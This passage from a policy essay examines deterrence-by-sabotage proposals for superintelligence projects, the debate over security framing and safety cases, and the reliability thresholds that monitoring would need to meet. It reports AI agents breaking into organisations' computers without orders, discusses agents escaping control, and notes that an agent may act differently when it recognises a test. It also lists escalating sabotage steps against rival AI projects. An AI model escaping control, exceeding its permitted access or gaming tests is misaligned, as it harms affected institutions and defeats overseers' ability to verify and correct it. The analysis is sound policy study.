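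In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a much-discussed paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping deterrence but directing it at governments. They name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Their central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one state races to build superintelligence, it may lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everybody else. Its rivals cannot accept either outcome, so they will sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has a reason not to race. The sabotage could escalate in stages:

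- spying on developers' messages and devices;
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
- physical attacks on data centres; and
- wider hostilities.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage relies on a human adversary, which loss of control otherwise lacks. One of the feared outcomes is a machine that escapes, but the threat is directed at a government with data centres to lose. It might make that government more careful before an escape, but it does not deter an agent that has already escaped.

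It would not help the hospitals either. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on projects that could upset the balance of power, and want rivals to leave everyday AI services alone. The freight agent is an ordinary commercial product, and the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were running tests or looking up statistics.

Another part of the strategy could work on an agent directly. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrain great powers by influencing their intent and terrorists by limiting their capabilities, the two factors in Singer's formula. An agent's capability can be limited without judging its intent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for example, that advanced chips should need regular electronic authorisation to keep working. The measure is meant for smuggled chips, but an authority could also refuse to renew the authorisation of servers running an escaped agent.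 It would first have to identify those servers, and all their other users would lose service too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that deterrence through sabotage could lead to military escalation and is more likely to slow AI development than to stop it. If projects became very resistant to hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

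Hendrycks and colleagues answer parts of this. They want states to agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections. They also think nobody could protect a project completely, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. But that argument applies to missile attacks, not to hacking. They also urge companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, and a company that did this well would also be harder for a foreign government to sabotage quietly.

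Covert sabotage might cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. An agency that corrupts a rival's training data wants the model to perform badly but cannot be sure how it will fail. If the developer does not notice and releases the model, an agent built on it could damage a hospital in a third country. Investigators would then have a saboteur to find, but one who did not intend that harm.

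### Whether security framing weakens safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race makes systems less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry. They start with the history of nuclear power and Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it people will accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death a year per 10,000 people.

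AI has no agreed limit of this sort. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have substituted their own judgments, citing competition with China and speculative dangers to humanity, and have changed the meaning of established terms in the process. A safety case used to be an argument that a system was acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. AI companies now apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how unlikely the catastrophe has to be. Officials may then approve unreliable systems for the armed forces, which would give real enemies more ways to attack and weaken the national security the policy was supposed to protect.

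Ortega's national security case is open to the same criticism. It relies on the newer kind of safety case and requires a judgement about whether a danger is "unacceptable", but Ortega does not define an acceptable one. The agency could set a figure, but if it left this to the companies, each would judge itself by its own standard.

Engineers in other fields set numerical limits on how often a safety device may fail. The lowest of four standard levels allows failure in 1% to 10% of the cases where the device is needed, and the highest allows it in at most 0.01%. Suppose a regulator required the freight company's monitoring to reach the third level, which allows at most 1 missed break-in attempt in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 realistic attempts without a miss. Even that would not be conclusive for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises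 a test.

Security framing is less closely tied to low standards than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues embrace the framing but want a very strict limit on the risk of losing control of AI. They recall that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and they think the limit for AI should be close to that. But they expect officials who fear falling behind to accept a chance above 10%. The two papers agree that competition pushes standards down. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrain competition with threats of sabotage, while Khlaaf and Myers West would have democratic institutions set the limits.

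Khlaaf and Myers West treated the autonomy of AI systems as largely speculative, but in 2026 agents broke into real organisations without orders. The Hugging Face breach does support them on who sets the limits, since OpenAI alone decided to run the test without its usual monitoring.

Their insistence on a particular use and setting also makes testing more practical. It is close to impossible to test whether a general-purpose model might ever break into a hospital, but much easier to check that a delivery-planning agent can connect only to approved suppliers' computers. If that restriction had held, the hospitals would have been safe from the agent whatever it was trying to do.
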